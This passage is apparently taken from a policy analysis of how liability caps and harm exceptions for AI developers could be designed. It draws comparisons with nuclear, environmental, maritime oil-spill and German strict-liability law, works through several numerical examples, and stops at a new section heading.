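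The ARCH Act is worded more narrowly, covering harm "caused by an AI model". Its general rule does not address deliberate misuse, so courts would have to decide whether the terrorists' crime broke the chain of causation, as defendants argue under current law. The act is somewhat clearer about released model weights, where it covers reasonably foreseeable harm from "any deployment". As drafted, the Illinois shield has a looser causal test than the ARCH Act, the template for strict liability. Campaigners who want the ARCH Act to cover terrorism could borrow the phrase "materially enabled" from the Illinois bill, which they oppose.

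SB 53 would count the attack if the model gave "expert-level assistance", but it excludes information that was publicly accessible elsewhere in substantially similar form. The FRONTIER Act has a similar exclusion and adds help with cyber weapons. This exclusion is reasonable in principle, because a developer should not be liable for repeating what is in a library. It would be difficult to apply if every step of the recipe had been published, but across 40 papers, and the model found the steps, corrected the errors and put them in order. The exclusion would help developers in a harm exception, but in a shield it would help victims by putting some attacks back under ordinary negligence law.

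The draft AEGIS Act, as reported, would not cover the nerve agent, because the only weapons it lists are biological. Anthropic may have good reasons for limiting an emergency power to the weapons it considers most dangerous. For liability, though, the families of people killed by a chemical weapon would need compensation as much as the families of people killed by a virus.

### Official classification: the lesson of Three Mile Island

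If a statute doesn't say who decides whether an event was catastrophic, each court decides for itself. If the threshold were 100 deaths, for example, one jury might attribute 97 deaths to a model while another, hearing different experts, attributed 104. The cap could then apply to some victims' claims but not to others from the same accident.

American nuclear law tried to prevent this with a category called the "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", which Congress added to the Price-Anderson Act in 1966. Only the government can declare one. For a power plant, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now decides, and no court may review its decision. A declaration makes the operator give up certain defences, so victims do not have to prove fault, though they still have to prove that the accident caused their injuries. This brings the operator close to strict liability, but it is not a harm exception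 because the cap on nuclear liability still applies.

Under the NRC's rules, an accident has to meet two tests. The first is a substantial release of radiation beyond the site, for example enough to give someone there a whole-body dose above 20 rem. The second is substantial damage beyond the site. An accident meets this test if five people are killed or hospitalised within 30 days with clinical signs of radiation injury, or if total damage reaches $5 million.

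In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and well over 100,000 people left their homes. It was the worst accident in the history of American commercial nuclear power, but in April 1980 the NRC decided that it was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. The highest estimated dose to anyone outside the plant was below 0.1 rem, less than 1/200 of the level required by the first test. Because the accident failed that test, it could not qualify, however large people's financial losses were.

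Despite the decision, the plant's insurers agreed in 1981 to a $25 million settlement, $20 million of it for economic losses. Test cases brought by people who blamed the accident for their illnesses failed because the plaintiffs could not show that they had received enough radiation to cause them. A declaration would not have solved that problem, since victims would still have had to prove causation.

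The NRC has never declared an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. The Treasury has never certified an attack as an "act of terrorism" under the 2002 law that makes the government share insurers' terrorism losses, not even the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013. Officials may hesitate to apply such a label when it has large financial and political consequences. That hesitation would cost victims money under a harm exception, because the cap would stay in place, but it would preserve their claims under a catastrophe-only shield.

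For AI, a single official decision would still be better than dozens of conflicting verdicts about the same accident. But the NRC could measure or estimate radiation outside the plant, while no instrument measures how much a model contributed to a cyberattack. An AI agency would have to rely on logs that the developer holds, so its decision would be easier to dispute. It would therefore make sense to let courts review the decision, which Congress ruled out for nuclear accidents. A deadline would also help, since the NRC took more than a year to decide.

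### Classifying by insurability, complexity and time

The threshold could also be set at the most that private insurers can cover, with any harm above that amount counted as catastrophic. Private cover for an American nuclear accident is about $500 million. If each death is valued at $10 million, that amount corresponds to 50 deaths, close to SB 53's figure. This approach has the practical advantage of tying the definition to whether anyone other than the developer can pay.

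Insurers' capacity changes, however, and tends to shrink after a disaster, so the same accident might count as catastrophic one year and ordinary the next. A regulator could reduce this uncertainty by publishing the figure in advance each year. If insurers refused to cover a particularly reckless developer, a shield for uninsurable harm would protect that developer from almost all liability, while an exception for such harm would expose it to unlimited liability. The figure should therefore reflect what insurers offer the whole industry, not one company.

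Another way to classify harm is by how complicated its causes are and how long it takes to appear. A delivery drone that crashes into a crowd does immediate damage, and the cause is fairly easy to trace, so ordinary liability law can deal with the crash even if many people die. A blackout that begins when several companies' AI agents react to each other is just as sudden, but victims may not know which developer to sue. They would benefit more from a rule that makes the developers jointly liable than from a higher cap. Injuries to chatbot users may build up over years, so those victims need time to sue and a way to combine their evidence.

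These distinctions are too vague to decide alone whether a developer owes $500 million or $50 billion, and a threshold of deaths or dollars is much easier to apply. They are more useful for choosing the rules that accompany the threshold, such as the period for adding up losses and the deadline for claims. Existing definitions fit slow, complicated harm worst. If a factory used an AI system to design a new solvent, and the solvent seeped into groundwater for 15 years before anyone tested for it, there might be no single incident to classify and no 12-month period in which the damage passed $1 billion.

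## How to define and value harm to the environment

The solvent might fall outside these definitions even if it all leaked in one day, because much of what it damaged would belong to nobody. A law that protects nature as well as people and property needs a test for ecological harm, a way to value it, and someone entitled to claim for it.

Suppose an AI system that controls a chemical plant misreads a sensor and releases waste into a river. Nobody dies or falls ill, but the waste kills most of the life in 100 kilometres of the river, and restoring it would cost $300 million.

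When a leak poisons a river, a fish farm downstream may lose its stock, and farmers may lose the crops they watered from the river. The owners can sue for these property losses under ordinary tort law. Pollution statutes often let a public authority recover the costs of stopping the leak and removing the poisoned sediment from the polluter. The leak may also kill wild fish and the insects and plants they lived on, and reduce the river's capacity to filter water. Ordinary tort law usually gives private citizens no claim for this harm, though American states sometimes sue as trustees of rivers and wildlife.

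Market prices greatly understate this last kind of loss. If the wild fish would have sold for $2 million, their price would be less than 1% of the cost of restoring the river.

### What the AI definitions leave out

The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act counts harm to people, infrastructure and property, but has no category for water, soil, species or ecosystems. A spill that killed a river could qualify if it also shut down a city's water supply, but not for the damage to the river itself.

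The other American texts have the same gap. The "rights in property" in Illinois SB 3444 might include a fishing right or a state's ownership of the riverbed, but these would rarely be worth $1 billion. California's SB 53 defines property broadly but still does not cover nature that nobody owns. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* indicates that New York's RAISE Act and the draft Great American AI Act use the same categories. The federal draft drops the "single incident" requirement, so property damage from a slow leak could add up, but damage to unowned nature still would not count.

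Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act may be broader. CNA describes its money threshold as applying to "damages", which could include restoration costs if the draft doesn't limit the word to property.

SB 3444's shield omits ecological harm, which helps the public because developers stay liable for that harm under ordinary law. The ARCH Act also omits it, so a state suing over the river has to prove negligence or a defect.

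The omission would do the most damage in a statute that caps liability generally but lifts the cap for certain harms. If the cap were $50 million per event and were lifted only for 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage, the public would have to either pay at least $250 million to restore the dead river or leave it as it is.

### Existing tests for ecological harm

The European Union's *Directive 2004/35/EC* (2004), or the Environmental Liability Directive, requires polluters to prevent and repair damage to nature. It leaves personal injury, damage to private property and lost income to other laws. Damage to water counts if it significantly worsens the water's ecological, chemical or quantitative status, and damage to a protected species or habitat counts if it significantly sets back its conservation. Contamination of land counts only if it creates a significant risk to human health,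 so a spill that killed everything in a field but posed no significant risk to human health would not count as land damage.

Authorities judge whether harm to a protected species is significant from measurable facts, such as how many animals died, how rare the species is and how quickly it can recover. They can disregard losses smaller than the species' normal fluctuations, or damage that nature will repair within a short time. Proven harm to human health is always significant. The European Commission's *Guidelines providing a common understanding of the term 'environmental damage'* explain the test in a separate chapter for each kind of damage.

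The directive imposes strict liability for a list of risky activities. These include running industrial plants that need a pollution permit, managing waste, handling dangerous chemicals and releasing genetically modified organisms. Developing AI is not on the list. A company whose activity is not listed is liable only if it was at fault, and only for damage to protected species and habitats.

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or "serious harm to property or the environment". But the act does not define serious environmental harm, and the definition determines which incidents companies must report rather than what they owe in damages. The duty to report may not apply to the chemical plant. The act's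 list of high-risk uses in infrastructure includes the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity but not chemical production, so the plant's control system would have to qualify as high-risk another way, for example as a safety component of regulated machinery.

The ENMOD Convention, a 1977 treaty against manipulating the environment as a weapon, is more precise. It prohibits hostile techniques with "widespread, long-lasting or severe" effects, and the negotiators agreed what each word means:

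- Widespread means an area of several hundred square kilometres.
- Long-lasting means a period of months, or about a season.
- Severe means serious or significant disruption or harm to human life, natural and economic resources, or other assets.

The Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD) covers effects that are widespread, long-lasting *or* severe, so any one of these is enough. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which protects the environment in war, requires damage that is widespread, long-term *and* severe, and its negotiators generally understood "long-term" to mean decades. Damage to a river that lasted five years would be long-lasting under ENMOD but probably not long-term under the protocol. The ENMOD negotiators also stated that their definitions apply only to that treaty, so an AI statute that borrowed the words would have to define them again.

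The EU's Environmental Crime Directive of 2024 sets two levels of harm. Unlawfully releasing a substance is a crime if it causes, or is likely to cause, "substantial damage" to air, soil, water, an ecosystem, animals or plants. Courts assess the damage by its extent, duration and reversibility, and by the environment's prior condition. A more serious offence covers destroying an ecosystem of considerable size or environmental value, or causing widespread and substantial damage that is irreversible or long-lasting. For many of these crimes, member states must set the maximum fine for companies at no less than 5% of worldwide turnover or €40 million, though the fines do not necessarily pay for restoration.

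France's parliament added a civil claim for ecological harm to the Civil Code in 2016, after the courts had recognised such harm in an oil spill case. Whoever is responsible must repair any "non-negligible" harm to the elements or functions of ecosystems, or to the collective benefits that people draw from the environment. The code sets no monetary minimum and no cap.

The tests give different answers for the river:

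| Legal test | Does the river qualify? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act | No, unless the spill significantly disrupts infrastructure | No deaths or injuries, and no ecological category |
| Illinois SB 3444, California SB 53, New York RAISE Act | No | Property damage is far below $1 billion |
| EU Environmental Liability Directive | Yes | The water's ecological and chemical status is significantly worse |
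| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Almost certainly | Serious harm to the environment, at any cost |
| ENMOD Convention | No | The damage is severe, but nobody used the river as a weapon |
| EU Environmental Crime Directive | Only if someone acted unlawfully and was at least seriously negligent | The damage is substantial, but an accident without fault is not a crime |
| French Civil Code | Yes | The harm is more than negligible |

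The tests that the river passes were all designed for purposes other than lifting a liability cap. The French test would lift the cap for almost any spill, and the Environmental Liability Directive can apply to damage in one small protected habitat. A legislature could combine the directive's definition of damage with a minimum restoration cost, such as $100 million.

However, restoration cost is a bad measure of damage that nobody can repair. If the waste wiped out a fish that lived only in that river, money could not bring it back, and the restoration cost might be lower than for a species that a hatchery could breed. A harm exception should therefore have an alternative test for irreversible damage, and the more serious offence in the Environmental Crime Directive is probably the best existing model.

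### Who would pay for the river

Under the Environmental Liability Directive, the chemical company would normally pay because it is the "operator", meaning whoever runs or controls the polluting activity. Here that activity is running the plant, not the AI system. National law can extend the term to anyone with delegated "decisive economic power over the technical functioning" of the activity. An AI company that managed the whole plant under contract might qualify, but one that only supplied the software probably would not.

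The chemical company can avoid the cost if it proves that a third party caused the damage despite appropriate safety measures. That defence would fit a hacked plant better than one whose managers let an AI system control the valves with no independent cut-off. Member states may also excuse a company that was not at fault if its permit expressly authorised the release, or if scientific knowledge at the time gave no reason to expect the damage. This last defence resembles the development risk defence in product liability, and could matter for accidents involving new AI systems.

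The directive has no cap of its own, though it preserves shipowners' right to limit their liability. It also doesn't require financial security. Member states only have to encourage insurance and similar products, so a plant owner with few assets could leave the authority to pay.

American law does cap this kind of harm. Under Superfund, federal, state and tribal governments can claim for damage that hazardous substances do to natural resources, without proving fault. For most facilities, these damages have a limit of $50 million per release, which Congress set in 1980 and has never adjusted for inflation. Clean-up costs have no limit. (Congress included a conduct exception, which removes the cap for wilful misconduct and some safety violations.)

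Whether work counts as clean-up or restoration can therefore change a company's liability by more than the amount of the cap. If $200 million of the river's $300 million went on removing poisoned sediment and $100 million on replanting and restocking, the chemical company would owe $250 million. If a court treated the entire cost as restoration, the company would owe only $50 million. An AI statute that capped ecological harm separately would cause the same disputes unless it defined which work belongs in each category.

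Superfund would probably not make the AI developer liable. Under the *Bestfoods* ruling, an operator must run the polluting facility itself, and selling control software does not obviously meet that test. A state that wanted the developer to contribute would have to sue it under ordinary tort law.

### From damage to a bill

The Environmental Liability Directive values harm to water, species and habitats mainly by what it takes to replace them. The authority starts from the baseline, which is the condition they would now be in if the damage had not happened. The baseline can include earlier harm from other sources. If farm runoff had already killed half the fish in a river before a chemical company's spill killed the rest, the company would have to restore only the half that the spill killed.

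The company then proposes ways to return the river to its baseline, which the directive calls primary remediation. This can mean removing sediment and restocking fish, or leaving the river to recover by itself. The authority decides which measures to require. If these measures cannot fully restore the river, the company must provide similar natural resources elsewhere, preferably nearby (complementary remediation).

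Even if the river recovers fully, it does less for wildlife and people in the meantime. The company must make up for these interim losses with further improvements to nature, at the same site or another one (compensatory remediation), rather than by paying money to the public.

Habitat equivalency analysis is a common way to work out how large the further improvements should be. American agencies developed the method for pollution claims, and it fits the directive's preference for replacing what was lost with something of the same type, quality and quantity. It measures losses and gains in hectare-years, where one hectare-year is everything a healthy hectare does for nature in a year. A discount rate, often 3% a year, gives less weight to later losses and gains.

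Suppose the spill also poisons 100 hectares of wetland beside the river, which then recovers over four years:

| Years after the spill | Share of the wetland's functions lost | Hectare-years lost | Discounted at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100 | 100.0 |
| 1 | 75% | 75 | 72.8 |
| 2 | 50% | 50 | 47.1 |
| 3 | 25% | 25 | 22.9 |
| Total | | 250 | 242.8 |

The company offers to improve a degraded wetland nearby. From year 3, each hectare there will provide half a hectare-year more than before, for 20 years. After discounting, that is a gain of 7.01 hectare-years per hectare, so the company has to improve:

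242.8 ÷ 7.01 ≈ 35 hectares

Improving 35 hectares at $100,000 each costs the company $3.5 million, on top of the cost of restoring the original wetland. If the gains began ten years later, it would have to improve 47 hectares. This gives the company a reason to start quickly, which is an aim of the directive.

If the original wetland never recovered more than 80% of its functions, the company would need about 122 hectares to make up for the permanent loss as well. The extra 87 hectares would cost $8.7 million. The directive lets an authority accept a less complete recovery if the company makes up the difference elsewhere, and improving other land would be cheaper if restoring the last 20% cost more than $8.7 million. But the people and animals near the original wetland might gain little from a better one 50 kilometres away.

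The calculation is reliable only if it accurately measures the ecological benefits each hectare provides. Assessors often rely on one indicator, such as plant cover, but a wetland with plenty of reeds may still lack the birds that once nested there. The method also assumes that one habitat can replace another, which is false for a species that lives only in the damaged habitat.

When no suitable replacement exists, the directive allows authorities to value the loss in money. One technique is to ask people how much they would pay to prevent such damage. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, researchers working for Alaska used a survey of this kind to estimate that American households valued the loss at $2.8 billion. Exxon settled the governments' civil claims for $900 million. Critics of such surveys object that people answer carelessly when they do not have to pay. An insurer would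 probably find restoration costs much easier to predict than survey results.

The directive also lets the authority stop requiring further work if the river no longer poses a significant risk to health, water or protected wildlife and the cost of the work would be disproportionate to its environmental benefit. This limits the company's bill, but unlike a cap, which is a fixed sum, the limit depends on what the money would achieve.

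### Who may claim

Nature cannot sue, so each law has to name someone to act for it. Under the Environmental Liability Directive, only a public authority can make the company repair the damage. Affected people and environmental groups can ask the authority to act, and can go to court or another independent body if it refuses, but they cannot claim compensation under the directive. An authority that does the work itself generally has five years to seek its costs from the polluter. The directive stops applying 30 years after the release, which would be long enough to cover the solvent that seeped into groundwater for 15 years.

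France lets more parties sue, including the state, its biodiversity office, affected local authorities and environmental associations at least five years old. Courts order restoration first, and any damages they award must go towards repairing the environment. Trustees under Superfund must likewise spend what they recover on restoring or replacing the damaged resources.

The ARCH Act would need other changes even if its definition covered ecological harm. It gives the right to sue to "any person suffering catastrophic harm", which covers a fish farmer more easily than a river. The attorney general could seek civil penalties and "other appropriate relief", perhaps including an order to restore the river. But the act does not require the penalties to be spent on restoration, and nobody else clearly has the right to claim the $300 million.

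### Living modified organisms

An AI system could also help design an organism that damages ecosystems. The main treaty on paying for such damage is the Nagoya-Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol, which countries adopted in 2010 and took effect in 2018. It covers living modified organisms (those with new combinations of genetic material made through modern biotechnology) that have crossed a border. The United States is not a party to the treaty.

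The protocol defines damage as an adverse effect on biodiversity, taking into account risks to human health, that is significant and can be measured or observed. Signs that an effect is significant include a change that will not reverse naturally within a reasonable time and a loss of what the ecosystem provides. Authorities can require the operator to contain the organism and restore the environment, or they can do the work themselves and charge the operator for it.

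The "operator" is anyone in direct or indirect control of the organism, and each country decides whether that includes the organism's developer, producer, importer or carrier. A company whose AI model proposed the genetic sequence would probably not be an operator unless it also had some control over the organism.

Article 8 of the protocol lets countries limit the costs that authorities can recover. It sets no minimum for these limits and requires no exceptions for the largest harms, so a country could adopt a low cap that applies even to them. Countries may also require financial security but do not have to. The EU is a party to the protocol, but its Environmental Liability Directive does not cap recoverable costs. EU Monitor notes that the directive covers any deliberate release of genetically modified organisms.

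A cap on response costs could be particularly harmful when an organism escapes, because it can reproduce. Suppose a modified bacterium gets into a lake, and removing it would cost $20 million in the first month but $300 million a year later. Without a cap, acting early saves the operator $280 million. With a $50 million cap, it saves only $30 million, and an operator that hoped the bacterium would die out by itself might decide to wait. A legislature that wants a cap could make it conditional on the operator promptly reporting and containing the organism.

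### Harm with no single event or author

Liability works poorly for greenhouse gas emissions from the electricity that data centres use. Suppose a data centre uses 1 terawatt-hour a year from a grid that emits 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. That electricity would account for 400,000 tonnes a year, or about 0.001% of the roughly 40 billion tonnes that people emit worldwide. If a court held the data centre responsible for that share of a flood that did $1 million of damage, the victim would receive $10, even assuming that climate change caused the whole flood.

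The victim would also have to choose a defendant. The power stations released the gas, the data centre bought the electricity, and several AI developers may have rented its computers. The European Union's Environmental Liability Directive applies to diffuse pollution only where the damage can be linked to individual operators. According to its preamble, liability is unsuitable for widespread pollution without such a link.

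In a Peruvian farmer's suit against the power company RWE, a German appeal court accepted in 2025 that a large emitter could in principle be liable for its share of climate damage. But it dismissed his claim because the risk of a flood reaching his house was too low. The farmer attributed about 0.4% of historical industrial emissions to RWE, hundreds of times the share of the data centre in the example.

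In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) groups the ecological effects of energy-intensive computing with other harms that are complex, slow and diffuse. She argues that governments and companies tend to spend too little on preventing such harms because each can leave the cost to others. Raising or removing a liability cap would not change that, since few victims could win a claim. A carbon price charges for each tonne emitted, so no one has to identify a victim. At $100 a tonne, the electricity in the example would cost an extra $40 million a year, which a developer could reduce by using less or cleaner power.

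Some of a data centre's environmental harm is local and easier to trace. The directive imposes strict liability for taking water from the environment where this requires a permit. If a data centre's own wells drained a protected wetland, the authority could identify the operator, measure the loss and order the operator to restore the wetland.

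## Separate limits for separate harms: shipping and German law

Superfund's $50 million limit applies to natural resource damages but not to clean-up costs. Shipping law also treats harms separately, with more money available under each limit. One treaty caps most of what a shipowner can owe after an accident but excludes tanker oil spills and nuclear damage, which come under other laws. Despite this exception to the general cap, liability for a tanker spill is still limited, because the rules for those spills set their own cap.

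### The shipowner's general cap

Countries adopted the Convention on Limitation of Liability for Maritime Claims in 1976 and revised it in 1996. It caps liability according to a ship's gross tonnage, a measure of internal volume. The cap applies separately to each accident and covers both negligence and strict liability claims. Deaths and injuries have one limit, and property damage and most other losses have another. If claims exceed a limit, claimants share the money in proportion to their losses.

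The limits are in special drawing rights (SDR), a unit based on several currencies and worth about $1.44 in mid-2026. For property damage, the owner of a ship of up to 2,000 tons owes at most 1.51 million SDR. Each further ton adds 604 SDR up to 30,000 tons, 453 SDR up to 70,000 tons and 302 SDR above that. For a container ship of 100,000 tons, the limit is:

1.51 million + (28,000 × 604) + (40,000 × 453) + (30,000 × 302) ≈ 45.6 million SDR

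That is about $66 million. The limit for deaths and injuries is twice as high.

Member countries can raise these limits without negotiating a new treaty. LegaCarta's *Protocol of 1996 to amend the Convention on Limitation of Liability* gives the original property limit for the smallest ships as 1 million SDR. The current limits, which took effect in 2015, are 51% higher. An AI statute with a fixed dollar cap could include a similar procedure so that the cap keeps up with inflation.

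Article 3 of the *Convention on Limitation of Liability for Maritime Claims*, reproduced by the University of Oslo, excludes some claims from the general cap. These include oil pollution damage, as the main tanker treaty defines it, and nuclear claims under any treaty or national law "governing or prohibiting" limits on liability. The amount owed on an excluded claim depends on whatever law applies instead, so a nuclear claim can be capped in one country and unlimited in another.

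### Three layers of money for tanker spills

Under the 1992 Civil Liability Convention, a tanker's owner is strictly liable for pollution from its oil, with narrow defences such as war or sabotage. The treaty channels liability to the owner, so victims generally cannot sue the crew or the company that hired the ship. The owner of a tanker carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil must have insurance, and victims can claim directly from the insurer. (Misconduct can remove the owner's cap, and the United States has its own oil spill law.)

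Two international funds add money when the owner's share is too small to cover the damage. They also pay if the owner is insolvent or has a valid defence, though not for spills caused by war.

| Layer | Who pays | Total available, including the layers above |
|---|---|---|
| Tanker owner | The owner's insurer | 4.51 million SDR for ships of up to 5,000 tons, rising to 89.77 million SDR ($129 million) at 140,000 tons |
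| 1992 Fund | Companies that receive oil by sea | 203 million SDR ($292 million) |
| Supplementary Fund | The same kind of companies, in the countries that have joined | 750 million SDR ($1.08 billion) |

The owner of a 100,000-ton tanker owes up to 64.5 million SDR for a spill, 41% more than the general property limit for a ship of that size. With both funds, victims can draw on more than 16 times the general limit, but access depends on which funds their country has joined. In January 2026, the first fund covered 122 countries and the second only 33, according to IOPC Funds' *Status of the 1992 Fund Convention and the Supplementary Fund Protocol* (2026).

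The tanker *Prestige* broke up off north-western Spain in November 2002, before the third layer existed, and spilled about 63,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. The owner's limit was about €23 million, and the 1992 Fund brought the total available to €171.5 million. The fund could not tell how large the claims would be, so it at first paid only 15% of each assessed loss. Spain's government compensated many victims itself.

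In 2018, Spain's Supreme Court put the losses from the *Prestige* spill at more than €1.4 billion, of which about €885 million was damage the treaties cover. The owner and the 1992 Fund together had enough to pay about a fifth of that amount. At the exchange rate used for the *Prestige*, today's limit of 750 million SDR would be about €950 million, enough to pay the full €885 million.

The remaining €554 million was for environmental and moral damage that the fund does not compensate. The tanker treaties cover reasonable measures to restore the environment, but not the abstract value of what the oil destroyed. A special regime can therefore provide far more money than the general cap allows while covering fewer kinds of harm.

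The *Prestige* spilled its oil a year before the 1992 Fund's limit rose. SPREP, the Pacific islands' environmental organisation, notes that countries had agreed in 2000 to raise both the owner's limit and the fund's by about 50%, but the increase applied only to spills from November 2003. In 2003, countries also agreed to create the Supplementary Fund.

### Who fills the funds

A company contributes to the 1992 Fund if it receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a year. Member countries decide each year how much to collect. A general account covers only the first 4 million SDR of each spill (IOPC Funds, 2025), and the fund raises the rest as claims come in instead of keeping a large reserve.

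This works well for slow, numerous claims. After the small tanker *Princess Empress* sank in the Philippines in 2023, the fund and the owner's insurer approved assessments of 38,930 claims, according to the International Spill Control Organization's *Summary of the IOPC Funds Governing bodies meetings*. They had paid 34,063 of them by November 2025, when the fund asked oil receivers for another £5 million.

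However, the levy depends on how much oil a company receives, so a refinery that hires well-maintained tankers pays as much per tonne as one that hires old ones. Shipowners' strict liability gives them some incentive to take care, but the owner's share can be tiny for a small tanker. Owners of smaller tankers have therefore voluntarily agreed to reimburse the 1992 Fund up to a total of 20 million SDR per spill. IOPC Funds' *1992 Fund Financial Review 2024* (2026) reports that this agreement applies to the *Princess Empress*.

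### An argument over an empty tanker

In June 2018, the *Bow Jubail* hit a jetty in Rotterdam and leaked heavy fuel oil from its fuel tanks. The ship could carry either oil or chemicals, and it had no cargo on board. If it counted as an oil tanker on that voyage, the tanker treaties applied. Otherwise, a separate treaty on ships' fuel applied. That treaty makes the owner strictly liable but keeps the general maritime cap.

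| | Ordinary ship | Oil tanker |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's limit | 14.3 million SDR | 16.0 million SDR, or 20 million under the voluntary agreement |
| Total available to victims from the owner and the 1992 Fund | 14.3 million SDR | 203 million SDR |

Losses came to an estimated €80 million. Under the general cap, victims would have recovered roughly a fifth of that, but the tanker system had enough to pay them in full.

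Under the tanker treaty, a ship that can carry other cargoes still counts as a tanker on any voyage after carrying oil, unless someone proves that no oil residues remain on board. The owner could not prove this, and the Dutch courts ruled against the owner three times, finally in March 2023. That left victims just over a year to protect their claims against the fund. The International Spill Control Organization reports that the fund told claimants who had only notified it of their claims that they should have sued by 23 June 2024, six years after the spill.

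The choice of treaty would have changed the owner's bill by less than 6 million SDR. Nearly all the money at stake belonged to the oil receivers, but the victims had to wait while the courts decided which treaty applied.

### A treaty for hazardous cargo, three decades late

A ship carrying chlorine or liquefied gas could kill many people without spilling any oil. Countries adopted a treaty for such accidents in 1996, the Hazardous and Noxious Substances (HNS) Convention, and revised it in 2010. It is still not in force. IOPC Funds' *Status of the HNS Convention and 2010 Protocol* (2026) gives 29 November 2027 as the date it takes effect, with 13 member countries so far. The last condition for it to take effect was that these countries together receive at least 40 million tonnes of relevant cargo a year, and in May 2026 they reported 49.5 million.

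The treaty provides compensation in two layers, the shipowner's insurance and a fund paid for by cargo receivers. The shipowner owes up to 100 million SDR for substances carried in bulk and up to 115 million for packaged goods. Together the layers provide at most 250 million SDR, which PortCalls' *UN maritime treaty on hazardous cargo liability takes effect Nov 2027* puts at about $360 million. Claims for death and injury have priority for up to two-thirds of the money.

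The general maritime cap automatically excludes claims for tanker oil but not for hazardous cargo. A country that wants the special limits for hazardous cargo to apply without a conflict has to reserve the right to exclude these claims from the general cap. Sweden did so in 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol of 1996 to amend the Convention on Limitation of Liability*.

### Six limits in German law

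Germany sets its limits by activity. Most of its strict liability statutes have a cap, with no exception for the largest accidents:

| Statute | Section | Strictly liable party | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines Act | § 88 | Pharmaceutical company | €600,000 per person; €120 million for everyone harmed by the same medicine (or annuities up to set limits) |
| Genetic Engineering Act | § 33 | Operator of the laboratory or field trial | €85 million per event |
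| Environmental Liability Act | § 15 | Operator of a listed installation, such as a chemical plant | €85 million for deaths and injuries, and another €85 million for property |
| Road Traffic Act | § 12 | Keeper of a vehicle in automated mode | €10 million for deaths and injuries; €2 million for property |
| Product Liability Act of 1989 | § 10 | Manufacturer | €85 million for deaths and injuries from the same defect; no cap for products marketed from 9 December 2026 |
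| Atomic Energy Act | § 31 | Operator of a nuclear plant | Generally unlimited |

The German limits generally apply only to strict liability. A victim who can prove negligence can usually claim the full loss under § 823 of the Civil Code, whereas the shipping cap also limits negligence claims. An AI statute that followed the German model would let victims claim a capped amount without proving negligence, or the full loss if they could prove it. The European Parliament's 2020 draft took this approach, apart from its priority over product liability. A statute that followed the shipping model would limit the developer's liability much more reliably, but it would protect careless developers as much as careful ones.

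The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the government's bill for the new product liability law, dropped the overall cap for deaths and injuries in § 10 to comply with the EU directive. The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, complained in its opinion on the bill (2026) that this and other changes would raise manufacturers' costs. The bill became law without the § 10 cap, but the other caps remain.

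The cap for medicines remained because the directive lets member states retain and amend special liability systems that existed on 30 July 1985. No country had such a system for AI by then, so this exemption could not cover a new cap on product liability for AI.

The change also affects genetically modified organisms. If an organism escapes from a field trial, the €85 million cap applies. Once a company sells it as an approved product, the company falls under product liability law, which now has no cap for new products. The manufacturer holding the approval also cannot use the development risk defence if the defect results from genetic engineering. German law is therefore stricter after the organism reaches the market, although the company may know less about its risks during the trial.

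For automated driving, the keeper of the car is liable without proof of fault for up to €10 million for deaths and injuries, while the manufacturer of a new car with defective software faces no cap on liability. According to the bill's explanatory notes, victims are expected to claim from the car's insurer. This gives them a simple first claim, and the insurer can then seek reimbursement from the manufacturer.

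### Claims that fall between two statutes

Suppose a hospital's AI system recommends the wrong dose of a medicine and injures 500 people, each of whom loses €1 million. If the medicine was at fault, the €120 million cap would limit each person to €240,000. If the software was at fault, product liability would cover the full €500 million. Victims would therefore blame the software, and its developer would respond that the medicine was at fault.

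The developer might also argue that section 21 of the new act bars the claim, because it excludes injuries that result from using a licensed medicine, and an overdose is literally such an injury. If a court agreed, the victims might have no strict liability claim under either statute, since the Medicines Act mainly covers medicines that do harm when people use them as intended. But the explanatory notes describe the exclusion as one for medicines themselves, so a court would probably let the claim against the developer proceed.

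If the developer is outside the EU, as most leading ones are, its authorised representative in the EU can also be liable but may have few assets. A&O Shearman reports that the Bundestag asked the government to consider compulsory insurance for these representatives and a privately financed compensation fund. The Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026) reports that Germany's consumer federation had suggested at the committee hearing that a fund be set up, without taxpayers' money, if experience showed a need for one.

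### A special regime for AI catastrophes

A legislature could cap AI developers' liability at $1 billion per event and cover catastrophes under a separate system modelled on the tanker treaties. For example, the developer might be strictly liable for the first $1.5 billion of damage from a catastrophe and have to insure against it, and a fund that large AI users pay into might raise the total compensation available to $20 billion. This would combine a general cap with a harm exception and a catastrophe-only cap.

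Suppose the special system covers only harm that a model causes without meaningful human direction, and an AI agent does $12 billion of damage after a user gives it an ambiguous instruction. Under the general cap, victims would share $1 billion, or about 8% of their losses. Under the special system, they would recover everything. The developer would pay only $500 million more, but the fund would pay $10.5 billion instead of nothing. The strongest resistance to applying the special system would therefore probably come from the fund and the companies that pay into it.

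The tanker treaty's rule on oil residues suggests a way to settle such cases. The law could presume that the special system applies unless the developer or the fund proves that a person directed the harmful act. The developer has the logs, which victims usually lack. The fund could also pay victims while the dispute continues and recover the money from the developer or its insurer if the special system did not apply. Otherwise, victims might wait five years for a classification, as those in Rotterdam did.

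A court can apply a boundary based on the kind of accident before anyone has counted the losses, unlike a threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion. But such a boundary would exclude some very large disasters. If a person deliberately used the agent to do the same $12 billion of damage, the $1 billion cap would again apply to victims' claims. To avoid this, the special system could also cover any event above a high monetary threshold, whatever its cause.

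The legislature would also need a rule for the years before the fund exists. If the general cap took effect first and covered catastrophes in the meantime, a delay like that of the hazardous cargo treaty would limit victims to $1 billion per event for three decades. If the general cap applied only once the fund was ready to pay, developers would have a reason to help set up the fund quickly.

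## Caps that are lost through misconduct

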